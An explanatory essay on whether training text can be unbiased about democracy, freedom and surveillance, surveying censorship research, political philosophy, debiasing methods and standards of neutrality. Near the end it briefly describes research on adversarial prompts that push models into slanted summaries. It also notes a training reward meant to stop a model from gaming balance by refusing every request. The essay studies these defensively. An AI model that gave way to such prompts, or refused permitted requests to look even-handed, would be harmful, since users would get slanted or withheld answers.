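# Unbiased training data for contested political values: what it could mean for democracy, freedom and surveillance, and how to test for it

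## The question and the background it needs

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text called its corpus. From that text it picks up grammar, facts and attitudes, including attitudes about whether elections tend to bring calm or disorder, what makes a country free, and how closely a government may watch the people it governs. Developers, regulators and critics often ask that a corpus be unbiased. That request is hard to make precise for political values such as democracy and freedom, because reasonable people disagree about what these values mean and how much they matter. Any mix of text will therefore suit some people better than others.

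*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared two Chinese-language encyclopedias that developers were using as training text. Edits to Chinese Wikipedia appear at once, but the Chinese government has blocked the whole site since May 2015. Baidu Baike, which is not blocked, reviews edits before publishing them. It requires editors to register under their real names and allows only government media as sources for pages on national leaders, politics and the military. It was also about sixteen times larger than Chinese Wikipedia in 2019, so even developers with no interest in politics had a technical reason to prefer it.

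Yang and Roberts found that words for democracy and freedom appeared in noticeably different contexts in the two encyclopedias. Computer scientists already had methods for reducing gender and racial bias in language software. At the end of the paper, Yang and Roberts considered what such methods should aim for when the subject is democracy, freedom, surveillance or social control (their heading for repression and related ways of controlling a population). "What does unbiased look like in these circumstances," they asked, "and how would one test it?" Their one-sentence answer was a corpus from which no idea is excluded in advance, and they conceded that missing perspectives are hard to identify and restore afterwards.

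### How a model gets attitudes from text

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text, much of it from the web. The program receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

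Suppose a corpus contains a hundred passages with the words "After the election the country became more ...", and sixty of them continue with "unstable", thirty with "democratic" and ten with something else. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word. The average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, which are here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that has learned this text well will therefore finish the sentence with "unstable" twice as often as with "democratic", although nobody wrote a rule that elections are dangerous. Real sentences seldom repeat word for word, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and the tone of articles about elections in one country can carry over to a sentence about elections in another.

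A pre-trained model can express different opinions depending on the text that comes before. If its corpus includes both Wikipedia and the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, it can continue a sentence in the style of either. The language of the question can affect which style it uses. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, pointed out that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so most Chinese text comes from an internet that one government manages. ChatGPT at that time gave more praise in Chinese than in English when asked why Mao Zedong was a great leader. This was one leading prompt to one chatbot, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it proves it.

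In post-training, which comes next, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller, chosen set of sample answers and of answer pairs in which a person or another model has marked the better one. This stage turns a program that continues text into one that answers people, and it can change the political tone considerably. Asked whether elections make countries unstable, a post-trained model may lay out considerations on each side, even if the pre-trained version would mostly have continued a sentence about elections with "unstable". Even-handed answers are therefore only weak evidence that the pre-training corpus was balanced. A developer can also balance the corpus carefully and still end up with a slanted chatbot.

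Yang and Roberts studied word embeddings, an older and simpler technique. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words it appears near. Developers would download a ready-made set to use as the first layer of a smaller program. In a recorded talk about the research, the Center for the Governance of AI's *Margaret Roberts & Jeffrey Ding on Censorship’s Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, Ding, who studies Chinese AI, suggested that fully pre-trained language models might soon replace embeddings. Roberts thought this would make the origin of the training text matter more, because products built on such a model amplify whatever text was most plentiful. The shift itself has since happened, and nearly every current chatbot starts from a large pre-trained model.

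### Slant and omission

A corpus can be biased through the text it contains or the text it lacks. Slant is the first kind of bias, in which the text present tends to favour one side or one judgement. Yang and Roberts give the example of the word "democracy", which may be closer to "stability" in one set of embeddings and closer to "chaos" in another. They picked those two words because scholars of Chinese propaganda have described the Communist Party's long effort to present its own system as stable and prosperous and Western democracies as chaotic and in decline.

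Omission is the absence of a perspective, an event or an argument. Baidu Baike had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the usual Chinese name for the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. When Yang and Roberts tried to create one, the site automatically returned an error. The same thing happened with Wu'erkaixi, one of the student leaders of the protests. Yang and Roberts caution that nobody outside the company can tell how many pages are missing because of a government order.

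The two kinds of bias are connected. If a corpus has fifty articles that favour a policy and fifty that oppose it, deleting forty of the opposing ones leaves a heavy slant, though no one has rewritten a word. But deleting everything on a subject leaves no slant to find. In the Center for the Governance of AI talk, Ding asked Roberts why events or dissidents that censors had erased from the corpus would have negative associations rather than neutral ones. Roberts agreed that the results for such events and people were less decisive, and thought the missing entries were the likely cause. An auditor who tests only for slant can therefore mistake missing material for neutrality.

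Roberts suggested that a content filter trained on text without any forbidden topics might be worse at recognising those topics, which would hinder the state that removed them. She had not tested this. If she is right, omission also leaves a model without the knowledge to judge a subject at all, which is a different fault from a hostile opinion.

### Gallie and the disputes that do not end

Correcting a slant requires some idea of where the middle lies. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) gave a reason to expect that people will never agree on where it lies for a word like "democracy". Two people arguing over whether a picture is painted in oils can examine the paint, because they agree on what "painted in oils" means. If they argue over whether it is a work of art, they may disagree about the proper use of the term itself. Gallie held that for some concepts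 this second kind of dispute is endless but still genuine, with respectable arguments and evidence behind the rival positions.

Gallie sets fairly strict conditions for calling a concept essentially contested. The concept must praise an achievement that has several parts but is valued as a whole, and people must be able to rank those parts differently without contradicting themselves. What counts as the achievement must also be open to change as circumstances change, in ways nobody can specify in advance. Finally, each party must know that others use the word differently, and must use it against them. Gallie's example is a bowling game without scores or judges, in which the "champions" are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, another on spin. Each has supporters who call it the true champion, and no general rule exists for deciding between them.

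Gallie added two more conditions to separate a contested concept from a merely confused one. He recognized that one team might just be trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, in which case their quarrel would end if they stopped sharing a word. Under his conditions, all sides must trace their use of the concept to an original model whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps sustain or develop that model's achievement. For democracy, the model is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and he mentions how many movements claim descent from the French Revolution. He was much less confident that the rivalry does any good, and wondered whether competition over the word "democracy" would mostly inflame conflicts between nations.

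Some uses of the word can still be better than others. Gallie held that an argument can have force even for people it doesn't convert, and that someone who is wavering can have good reason to change sides. Whether officials falsified a vote count is also still a question for evidence, even if the people arguing about it disagree about what democracy is. The problem for training text is limited to disagreements that would remain if people agreed on the facts, but these make up a large part of disputes over political values.

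### How people dispute democracy, freedom and surveillance

The dispute about democracy is over what the word means. Gallie listed three possible primary meanings: the power of a majority of citizens to choose and remove governments; the equal right of all citizens, whatever their race, creed or sex, to reach positions of leadership; and the continuous participation of citizens in political life at every level. Gallie thought it was confused to treat the power to remove a government as indispensable, as many readers in Western countries will. He argued that a society with a great deal of equality and participation might respond to popular opinion without competing parties or a secret ballot.

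In another use of the word, a government is democratic if it serves the people, whether or not they could vote it out. Ding brought up a related case in the talk. The Chinese Communist Party has adopted the word *minzhu*, "democracy", placed it second in a list of twelve core values published in December 2013, and displays it on banners across Chinese cities. Someone who holds the electoral meaning will probably call this an abuse of the word rather than a rival meaning. Gallie would test whether the use descends from the tradition of struggles against inequality, but both sides would claim that the test favours them.

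People who argue about freedom often disagree about which kind they want. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) distinguishes two kinds. Negative liberty is the area within which a person can act without interference from others. Positive liberty concerns who or what is in control, and comes from the wish to be one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* illustrates the difference with a driver who turns towards the tobacconist out of a craving, knowing that the detour will probably mean missing a train for an important appointment. The driver has negative liberty because no one is interfering, but lacks positive liberty because the craving controls the choice.

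Defenders of negative liberty generally want strong limits on the state, while positive liberty can support collective self-government or an active welfare state. Berlin worried that rulers who claim to know what a person's "real" self wants can coerce that person and call it liberation. He also insisted that negative liberty has no necessary connection with democracy, since a liberal-minded despot might allow people wide freedom and an elected government might restrict it. Text that favours freedom therefore doesn't necessarily favour democracy, and an auditor who scores both on one scale will misread some of it.

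The two sides may not even be arguing about the same thing. Berlin wrote that the wish to govern oneself "is not a desire for the same thing" as the wish for a free area of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two liberties as rival interpretations of a single ideal, which is closer to Gallie's view. Berlin's wording implies that some disagreements in a corpus would disappear once a reader labelled the two senses. If they are instead rival interpretations of one ideal, the labels would only identify the sides, and the disagreement would remain.

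Surveillance fails Gallie's first condition, because calling something surveillance does not praise it. People who disagree about a network of street cameras mostly agree that it is surveillance. They disagree about how much surveillance is acceptable, who may run it, and who checks the people running it. Berlin's lecture, though not about surveillance, discusses where to draw the frontier between private life and public authority, which he called "a matter of argument, indeed of haggling". Hobbes wanted far more central control than Locke or Mill did, but by Berlin's account all three thought some part of life should stay free of it.

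What a person means by freedom affects the answer. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, a hidden camera that never leads to any action takes little of it away. The Stanford entry also describes a republican view, associated with Philip Pettit, on which a slave with a kindly master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any moment. On this view, unaccountable surveillance would be a loss of freedom even when nothing comes of it, but the same cameras might be acceptable under effective legal control.

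### What this means for an auditor

A corpus can be skewed towards one meaning of "democracy" as well as towards praise or criticism of it. Suppose two corpora each contain five hundred favourable and five hundred unfavourable sentences about democracy, but nearly all the sentences in the first are about competitive elections and nearly all those in the second are about whether the government serves the people's needs. Counting favourable and unfavourable sentences would not reveal this difference. A model trained on the first corpus will tend to complete "A country is democratic when ..." with something about voting a government out, and a model trained on the second with something about public welfare. Praise for "democracy" in the second corpus may well be praise for a government that holds no competitive elections.

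Ding raised a version of this point when he asked what would have happened if Yang and Roberts had chosen a target word such as "representation". Roberts answered that they had used a group of words related to democracy, including *minzhu*, and that a single word might behave differently from the group. An average over the group can hide the difference an auditor needs to see. It is safer to record first which meaning a passage uses, and then whether the writer approves of it. For freedom, the auditor would note whether the passage is about interference, self-mastery or arbitrary power. For surveillance, the auditor would note who watches whom and under what control, and would search for more than the word "surveillance", because a writer who approves of the cameras may call them "public safety".

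Someone still has to write the list of meanings. An auditor takes a side in the dispute over democracy whether or not the list includes the results-based meaning.

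## Why methods for removing gender and race bias do not carry over

Yang and Roberts mention three existing methods against gender and racial bias: altering the word embeddings, adding altered copies of sentences to the corpus, and training a model against a second model that detects the bias. An auditor who has a list of meanings could run any of them on democracy or surveillance and get an output, but would first have to decide which words are opposites, which words should be neutral, and what equal treatment would look like. Most people can answer those questions for gender, at least roughly, but they disagree about the answers for democracy.

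### Removing a direction from word embeddings

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined a popular set of word embeddings trained on Google News articles. The difference between two words' vectors (their lists of numbers) can carry meaning. In these embeddings, subtracting "woman" from "man" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

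To repair this, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as she/he, daughter/son and mother/father, and calculated the difference within each pair. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical procedure, to find the single direction, g, that best accounts for those differences. They also divided the vocabulary into words that involve gender by definition, such as "queen", and words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". They replaced the vector w of every neutral word with w − (w·g)g and rescaled the result to length 1. The product w·g, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far a word leans along g, so subtracting (w·g)g removes that lean.

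Three invented numbers per word are enough to see it work. Let the first number stand for gender, the second for being a person and the third for medicine:

- she = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- he = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)
- nurse = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8)

"She" and "he" differ only in the first number, so g is (1, 0, 0). Before the repair, the similarity of "nurse" to "she" is 0.48 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.58, and its similarity to "he" is 0. The lean along g is 0.48. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.36, 0.8), which becomes about (0, 0.41, 0.91) after rescaling. "Nurse" now has a similarity of 0.33 to both pronouns and is still mostly a medical word.

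The method for removing gender bias from word embeddings worked well by its inventors' measures. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she/he analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after it. The original embeddings completed "he is to doctor as she is to ..." with "nurse", and the debiased ones with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

Placing an occupation word at equal distance from male and female words can depart from workforce statistics. About 90% of American nurses are women, so a corpus that links nursing with women reflects a real pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues considered this objection and still recommended erring on the side of neutrality. In one of their examples, someone searches for a computer science PhD student, and two web pages are identical except that one is John's and the other is Mary's. Embeddings that place computing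 terms closer to male names can rank John's page higher. Being a man is not part of what "computer scientist" means, and the searcher has no good use for the association. Equal distance is therefore still a defensible target for an occupation.

### The same arithmetic on "democracy"

Suppose the first number now stands for order, the second for conditions in a country and the third for voting, with "stability" at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "chaos" at (−0.6, 0.8, 0). One encyclopedia gives "democracy" the vector (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), which leans towards stability, and another gives it (−0.48, 0.36, 0.8), which leans towards chaos. The procedure works as designed and turns both into (0, 0.41, 0.91), which has a similarity of 0.33 to both "stability" and "chaos".

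But it is hard to say whom the result would satisfy. People who think peaceful changes of government make democracies stable will object that the procedure has deleted a fact, and so will people who think competitive elections bring disorder. People who think the effect depends on the country would want the association to vary by country, which a single zero doesn't allow. The claim that democracy has no more to do with stability than with chaos is also a political position, and probably an uncommon one.

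The John and Mary argument, that a search engine should not use a person's gender to rank student pages, doesn't extend to political values. A reader who asks whether elections cause unrest wants a program to connect forms of government with their consequences.

A further step in the original method makes the problem worse. After neutralizing the neutral words, Bolukbasi and colleagues "equalize" chosen pairs, so that every neutral word is equally far from both members of a pair. "Babysit" ends up as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother", which seems fair. They acknowledged that the embeddings also lose the special sense of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation". If an auditor equalized "democracy" and "dictatorship" and treated "torture" and "newspaper" as neutral words, "torture" would have to be as close to "democracy" as to "dictatorship", and so would "newspaper". Scholars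 of government would not accept that as the starting point for a fair comparison.

### Swapping words in copied sentences

Data augmentation changes the training corpus rather than the embeddings. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, used it on programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", for example, such a program has to decide whether "she" is the physician or the secretary. The programs did better when the right answer matched a gender stereotype. Zhao and colleagues traced part of the problem to a standard training corpus in which over 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun were male.

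The researchers first replaced names with codes, so that "John went to his house" became "E1 went to his house". They then made a second copy of the corpus, using rules to exchange "he" with "she", "mother" with "father" and so on, and trained the programs on both copies. When they combined this swapped text with repaired embeddings, the best program's gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped cases fell from 27.2 points to 2.1 on test sentences that required knowledge of the world. These points are on F1, a common accuracy score out of 100. The program's score on ordinary text fell by less than one point.

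Swapping assumes that the altered sentence is as acceptable as the original. This is usually true for gender, because the placeholder E1 could stand for anyone and "E1 went to her house" contradicts nothing. But it sometimes fails. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a review, gives the example of "she gave birth", which careless swapping turns into "he gave birth".

Such failures would be normal with political text. Replacing "dictatorship" with "democracy" in "After the dictatorship fell, the country held its first free election" would produce a sentence in which a country holds its first free election after its democracy fell. An auditor could instead swap the judgements, for example by replacing "riots" with "celebrations" in a report on a disputed vote. The corpus would then contain one report that the vote led to riots and another that it led to celebrations.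 One of these is false, so a swap meant to make the model look even-handed about elections in general would teach it something false about a real event.

Surveillance poses an extra difficulty because it has no clear opposite. The opposite could be "privacy", which surveillance may reduce, or "neglect", which its defenders think would happen without it. Swapping in one word produces different sentences from swapping in the other.

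### Training against an adversary

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes a method that uses two models. The predictor performs the main task, such as estimating a person's income bracket from census data. The adversary predicts a protected attribute, such as the person's gender, from the predictor's output. If the adversary does better than chance, the output still carries information about that attribute, and the training procedure penalizes the predictor.

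At each step the procedure calculates two corrections to the predictor's internal numbers. Correction p would reduce the predictor's own error, and correction a would reduce the adversary's error. The procedure then applies p − (the part of p that lies along a) − αa. Subtracting the middle term keeps the predictor's correction from also reducing the adversary's error. The last term increases the adversary's error, and α sets how strongly. On the census data, the predictor's final error rates for the two groups were within 1% of each other.

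Zhang and colleagues also used artificial data to show why deleting the protected attribute isn't enough. Their program received the attribute and a second measurement correlated with it, which a program could still use as a stand-in if the attribute were deleted. The adversarially trained program kept the attribute and gave it a negative weight, which cancelled the attribute's influence on the second measurement. An auditor who deleted every sentence containing the word "democracy" would face a similar problem, because sentences about parliaments, protests and courts would still express attitudes to democracy.

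Using the method on political values requires labeling each passage with the attribute that the adversary will try to predict, such as whether the author supports competitive elections. The language model would then have to predict the next words without revealing that attribute. But "Because voters can remove bad rulers, ..." and "Because voters are easily misled, ..." lead to different continuations. A model that hid the difference could not continue either argument, and its users would lose both views.

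An auditor might choose a narrower task, such as sorting headlines into good and bad news, and ask for equal treatment of two countries. The auditor would then have to define equal treatment, and Zhang and colleagues give several definitions that generally conflict. Demographic parity requires the program to label the same share of headlines as bad news for both countries. Equality of odds requires that, for each correct label, the program make errors at the same rate for both countries. If 70 of 100 headlines about one country and 30 of 100 about the other really are bad news, a program that labels every headline correctly has equality of odds but not parity. To reach parity by labeling 50 headlines about each country as bad news, it would have to mislabel at least 20 about each.

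Equality of odds looks like the better choice, but it depends on correct labels. People could probably agree on labels for floods and harvests, but they would have more trouble agreeing on one for "Protesters surround parliament".

### What someone has to supply first

Together, the methods depend on three things: pairs of words that differ in the unwanted respect and little else, a set of words or predictions that ought to be neutral, and the target of no difference between the two sides. English has many such pairs for gender but fewer for race, which makes racial bias harder to remove. Bolukbasi and colleagues found "lawyer" and "legislator" near the white end of a racial direction and "butler" and "footballer" near the other end, but they left the removal of racial bias to future work. The target of no difference still makes sense for race, since few people would defend a program that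 treats a lawyer's race as relevant.

Gordon, Babaeianjelodar and Matthews (2020), in *Studying Political Bias via Word Embeddings*, tried to find such word pairs for American party politics. They collected tweets from 576 accounts of members of Congress and presidential candidates and saw no obvious set of pairs. So they looked through the words each party used most and proposed 28 pairs from their own knowledge of politics. They dropped six pairs that contained phrases and two that had a word missing from the data. The remaining 20 included invasion/immigration, illegal/refugee, hoax/investigation and capitalism/socialism.

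Gordon and colleagues describe their partisan word pairs, such as "immigration" and "invasion", as different words that the two parties use for the same or a parallel idea, not as opposites like "he" and "she". In this pair, "immigration" marks the Democratic side, although it is also the ordinary English word for the subject. A corpus that used it in its dictionary sense would therefore lean Democratic by this measure, and the neutral point would lie somewhere between "immigration" and "invasion". The pairs are also specific to one country and roughly one year, whereas "he" and "she" are general English words.

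Gordon and colleagues used their party direction to measure bias and did not try to remove it. Tweets by Republican presidential candidates scored 0.97, by far the highest of any group. That score would mean that nearly every word they checked lined up with the party direction, but the candidates' embeddings came from only 3,821 tweets, compared with 495,036 for House Democrats. The small sample may explain more of the result than the candidates' politics do. Even a perfect party direction would not capture attitudes to democracy, because each party praises democracy and accuses the other of endangering it.

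Choosing neutral words is no easier. For gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 gender-specific words from 26,377, then trained a classifier to extend the list to the full three million. They treated the rest as neutral, but admitted that the choice was partly subjective and that words such as "beard" and "rabbi" were hard to classify. Anyone adapting the method to politics would have to decide whether "election" belongs to "democracy" by definition, as "queen" belongs to "woman", or is a neutral word that has become associated with it. People who define democracy by competitive elections will answer differently from those who define it by service to the public.

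### When the judgement is part of the meaning

Editors cannot easily avoid these choices by removing only praise and blame, because in descriptions of surveillance these are hard to separate from the facts. "Police read journalists' messages in secret and without a warrant" contains no insult, but most readers will take it as criticism. Most will find "Police monitored a suspected bomber under a court order" reassuring, though it contains no praise. An editor could make both sound equally neutral by writing "Police carried out data collection", but that would delete whom the police watched, whether they did it openly and whether a court had agreed, which readers need to know in order to judge.

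The Chinese term *weiwen* is an even plainer example. Yang and Roberts chose it to represent social control, though it literally means "maintaining stability", and grouped it with terms such as "crime prevention", "petition reception" and "combating pornography and illegal publications". If an auditor removes the line running from chaos to stability, *weiwen* loses part of its literal sense along with the propaganda. The model then represents the officials' stated purpose less accurately and will be worse at explaining either the official case for the policy or the criticism of it, though someone who regards the term as a euphemism for repression may welcome the loss.

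### Attempts to remove political slant from models

Researchers have nevertheless tried to remove political bias, mostly from finished models. An early example is *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In the paper's example, GPT-2 continues "I'm from Massachusetts. I will vote" with "Hillary Clinton". Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and based the rewards on either word embeddings or a classifier. They did not need access to the training text. They reported that bias connected with gender, location and topic fell, both on their own measures and in human evaluation, and that the text stayed readable.

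Their example shows why it is hard to decide what to remove, though. Massachusetts voted for Clinton by a wide margin in 2016, so the continuation is a reasonable guess about a voter from that state, just as "she" is a reasonable guess about a nurse. Whether to remove it depends on the use. A chatbot shouldn't assume how a particular user votes, but a program that summarizes election results needs to include how states voted.

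Newer work follows much the same logic with a different technique. In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) built opposing prompts from the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with an economic and a social scale. They found directions in models' internal numbers that separated the two sides, and used them to adjust those numbers while the models were writing. This is close to the embedding method, with prompts in place of word pairs. In Urdu, one model's reported economic score moved from 2.5 to 0 and another's from −1 to 0.

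One of their measures counts words, and on the social scale "rights", "equality" and "justice" count as progressive, while "stability", "moral" and "traditional" count as conservative. The score is the difference between the two counts divided by their total. An answer that mentions "rights" three times and "stability" once gets (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5, so an accurate account of voting rights would register as slanted. An answer with none of the listed words gets 0, the ideal score, whatever else it contains. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that word lists can miss subtle bias, and warn that steering may suppress legitimate views, especially in languages with little training text.

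The target is easier to justify when a model has a source document to follow. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that push a model into writing slanted summaries. When the attack was a single biased prompt, telling the model to reason step by step brought its summaries close to the neutral baseline. A reader can check such a summary against the original text, although a faithful summary of a slanted text will also be slanted. There is no equivalent text for checking what a training corpus should contain.

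### Where swapping does work

Methods for removing gender and race bias do partly transfer to politics. If a model describes a minister's undeclared gift as "corruption" when the minister belongs to one party and "an oversight" when the minister belongs to another, we can call that biased without a theory of democracy. This is because the party names make a natural pair, the facts are the same, and most people accept that the same conduct deserves the same description.

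The best recent evidence comes from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), in which Phan, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to treat left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. For each training topic, another model wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. A judge model then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 to 5 between these two and gave the highest reward to 3, the midpoint. A separate reward for helpfulness stopped Qwen from achieving balance by refusing every request. On a public test of paired requests from opposing sides, Qwen's rate of even-handed treatment rose from 82% to 98%.

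That large improvement took only about a thousand training prompts. But the method depends on having two sides to compare. The 50 pairs that Phan and colleagues wrote for their own test include Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, who are plausible counterparts. They also include "systemic racism" and "rugged individualism", and "empathy" and "logic", which are odder matches, and it's unclear what treating them equally would mean. No pair covers democracy or surveillance. Phan and colleagues note that their pairs come from American and Western politics, that the model learns to treat any asymmetry in the model-written training answers as balance, and that a midpoint isn't necessarily the consensus.

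One could extend the idea to governments by asking a model to judge the same camera network, under the same legal controls, in Britain and in China. It would be useful to know whether the verdict changes when only the country's name does. But the test can't show how strict the verdict should be, since a model that approved every camera network would pass.

Swapping names also works better as a test of a model than as a change to its training data. Swapping Obama and Reagan in a history article produces the false claim that Reagan signed the Affordable Care Act. Zhao and colleagues could replace names with codes because their programs only had to match pronouns to people, but a general language model should also give correct answers about who signed the law.

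### How settled the gender case is

A critic could also object that this makes gender look too simple. Yang and Roberts point out in a footnote that debiasing methods are often inadequate, citing *Language (Technology) is Power*, a 2020 critical survey of research on "bias" by Blodgett and colleagues. Gordon and colleagues note that gender is more complicated than two ends of a line. Whether "nurse" should reflect the workforce or an ideal of equal treatment is a question of values, and so is the choice between parity and equal error rates.

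The difference between gender and democracy is partly one of degree, but it matters in practice. People who disagree about gender can often agree on a narrow rule, such as that a program sorting job applications should not prefer John to Mary, and developers can then use the methods to apply it. A rule to treat democracy and its alternatives alike is not comparable, because people disagree about whether they deserve to be treated alike.

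Even for gender, agreement on the rule doesn't guarantee that the method enforces it. Gonen and Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that embedding methods cover up gender bias without removing it. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, looked at how this can happen in three widely used kinds of embedding. Removing the main gender direction cut the lean of neutral words along that direction to almost nothing. This is close to guaranteed, since the measure uses the direction that the method has just deleted. Scores on an association test, which compares a word's closeness to two sets of words, fell slowly and unevenly, and sometimes rose, as Kresin and colleagues removed more directions.

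The main direction accounted for about 48% of the variation among the gender pairs, and it took ten directions to pass 93%. Removing more directions moved words further from their original positions and separated them from more of their former neighbours, which made the embeddings a less useful record of meaning. An auditor who deleted the direction from stability to chaos could therefore report a score of zero along it while "democracy" remained close to "riot", "deadlock" and "bankruptcy". A model that started from those embeddings could still learn the old association from those neighbours.

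## What a neutral corpus could mean: choosing a standard

"No difference between the two sides" doesn't work as a target for democracy or surveillance, so an auditor needs another standard of neutrality, meaning a stated rule for what mix of perspectives counts as unbiased. People who call a corpus biased usually have such a rule in mind but seldom state it, and the plausible rules conflict.

An invented corpus shows how much they conflict. It has 1,000 documents about police cameras in public places. In 600 of them the writer supports the cameras, in 300 the writer opposes them, and 100 give both sides. None comes from a person whom the police have watched. Suppose the auditor also knows four things about the country:

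- In a survey, 60% of people support the cameras, 30% oppose them and 10% are undecided.
- Among documents from sources the auditor considers reliable, such as courts, researchers and established newspapers, 40% are for, 40% are against and 20% give both sides.
- The interior ministry paid for 150 of the 600 favourable documents.
- A law makes it risky to publish complaints about the police, which is why people who were watched have written nothing.

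| Standard | Does the corpus pass? | What the auditor would change |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to public opinion | Yes | Nothing |
| Equal space for each side | No | Delete 300 favourable documents or add 300 opposing ones |
| Weight by evidence and source quality | No | Aim for 400 for, 400 against and 200 giving both sides |
| No idea excluded in advance | No | Find and admit complaints from people who were watched, in no fixed number |
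| The text that would exist without censorship or coercion | No | Remove the 150 paid documents and add an unknown number of complaints |
| No political text | No | Delete all 1,000 |
| An openly declared viewpoint | Not yet | Publish a description of the lean and the gap |

### Counting people, sides or sources

Matching the text to public opinion has a democratic appeal. Each person counts once, however much they publish, so a ministry can't increase its share of the corpus just by printing more. But censorship may have produced the opinions themselves. In the example, 60% of people support the cameras in a country where the ministry pays for favourable articles and critics of the police are afraid to publish, yet a corpus that matches that 60% passes. Small groups also nearly disappear under this rule. If one person in 200 has been watched, the people who have been watched get five documents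 in a thousand. The auditor must also decide whose opinion counts, since a Chinese-language corpus could match opinion in mainland China, in Taiwan or among Chinese speakers everywhere. Many researchers have compared chatbots' answers with opinion surveys, but *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this work doesn't argue that the distribution of public opinion is neutral.

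Equal space stops a majority from drowning out a minority. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own place in society. Someone choosing a rule for debate without knowing which side they would be on would have no reason to give either side more room. The United States once had a similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, many people believe the doctrine led stations to avoid controversial topics, and rules of this kind also risk giving equal air time to fringe views.

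The result also depends on how the auditor counts sides. Suppose the auditor splits the supporters of cameras into those who want them everywhere and those who accept them only under a court's control. With three sides instead of two, the opponents' fair share drops from a half to a third, although nobody has changed their mind. Stray and colleagues suggest making this less arbitrary by fixing a number of positions, k, and guaranteeing representation to every like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With five positions, the guarantee covers any such group with at least a fifth of the population. People who have been watched make up one in 200, so the guarantee would cover them only with at least 200 positions.

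Wikipedia's editors use a third kind of count. Under an early version of its neutral point of view policy, writers were supposed to describe debates rather than take a definite stand. The current policy also has a rule called due weight, under which articles should represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Popularity among editors or the public doesn't matter, so the article on the Earth needn't give space to people who think it is flat. This is the best of the standards for factual questions. On whether cameras reduce car theft, a careful crime study deserves more weight than a hundred angry comments, but the study can't settle whether less theft is worth the loss of privacy.

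Due weight also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which sources are reliable. Baidu Baike's rule that pages on national leaders may cite only government media works like due weight with a very short list of approved sources. Milder versions of the problem occur in free countries. Poibeau, in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, cites research showing that what developers call "good quality" text favours the language and perspectives of educated and affluent people. These may not be the people the police watch most. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, thinks neutral writing should present every main view sympathetically, through its best arguments and representatives. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, he complains that under the site's advice on closing discussions, editors determine a winning view instead.

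### Asking how the text came about

Yang and Roberts propose a corpus from which no idea is excluded in advance. This rule sets no proportions, so people who will never agree on how much text democracy's critics deserve may still agree that nobody should remove the critics' arguments beforehand. But the rule is easy to satisfy. A corpus with 999 documents favouring democracy and one opposing it passes, provided that nobody kept other opposing documents out.

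An auditor also can't apply the rule by reading the corpus alone. The same 1,000 documents would pass if people who were watched had been free to write but hadn't. The auditor has to find out what publishers refused to print and what the builder's filters removed. Nearly every builder excludes something, such as spam or threats, and a filter for threats may also catch furious but legitimate complaints about the police. Even Stray and colleagues, who think suppressing dangerous but widely held views is usually a bad idea, make an exception for incitement to imminent violence. So the rule needs a list of acceptable exclusions, which people will also argue about.

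A more ambitious standard is the text that people would have written if no government had blocked, threatened or paid them. It treats coercion as the fault to correct and, in principle, gives the auditor exact proportions without a judgement about who is right. But nobody can observe this text. Yang and Roberts explain that censorship affects who becomes an editor, what information editors have, what they are willing to contribute and what reviewers let through. They used Chinese Wikipedia as the closest available approximation, but censorship has changed it too. They cite one estimate that the 2015 block reduced the site's traffic by about three million page views a day, and a study that found that after a block in 2005, even contributors outside mainland China wrote less because they had fewer readers.

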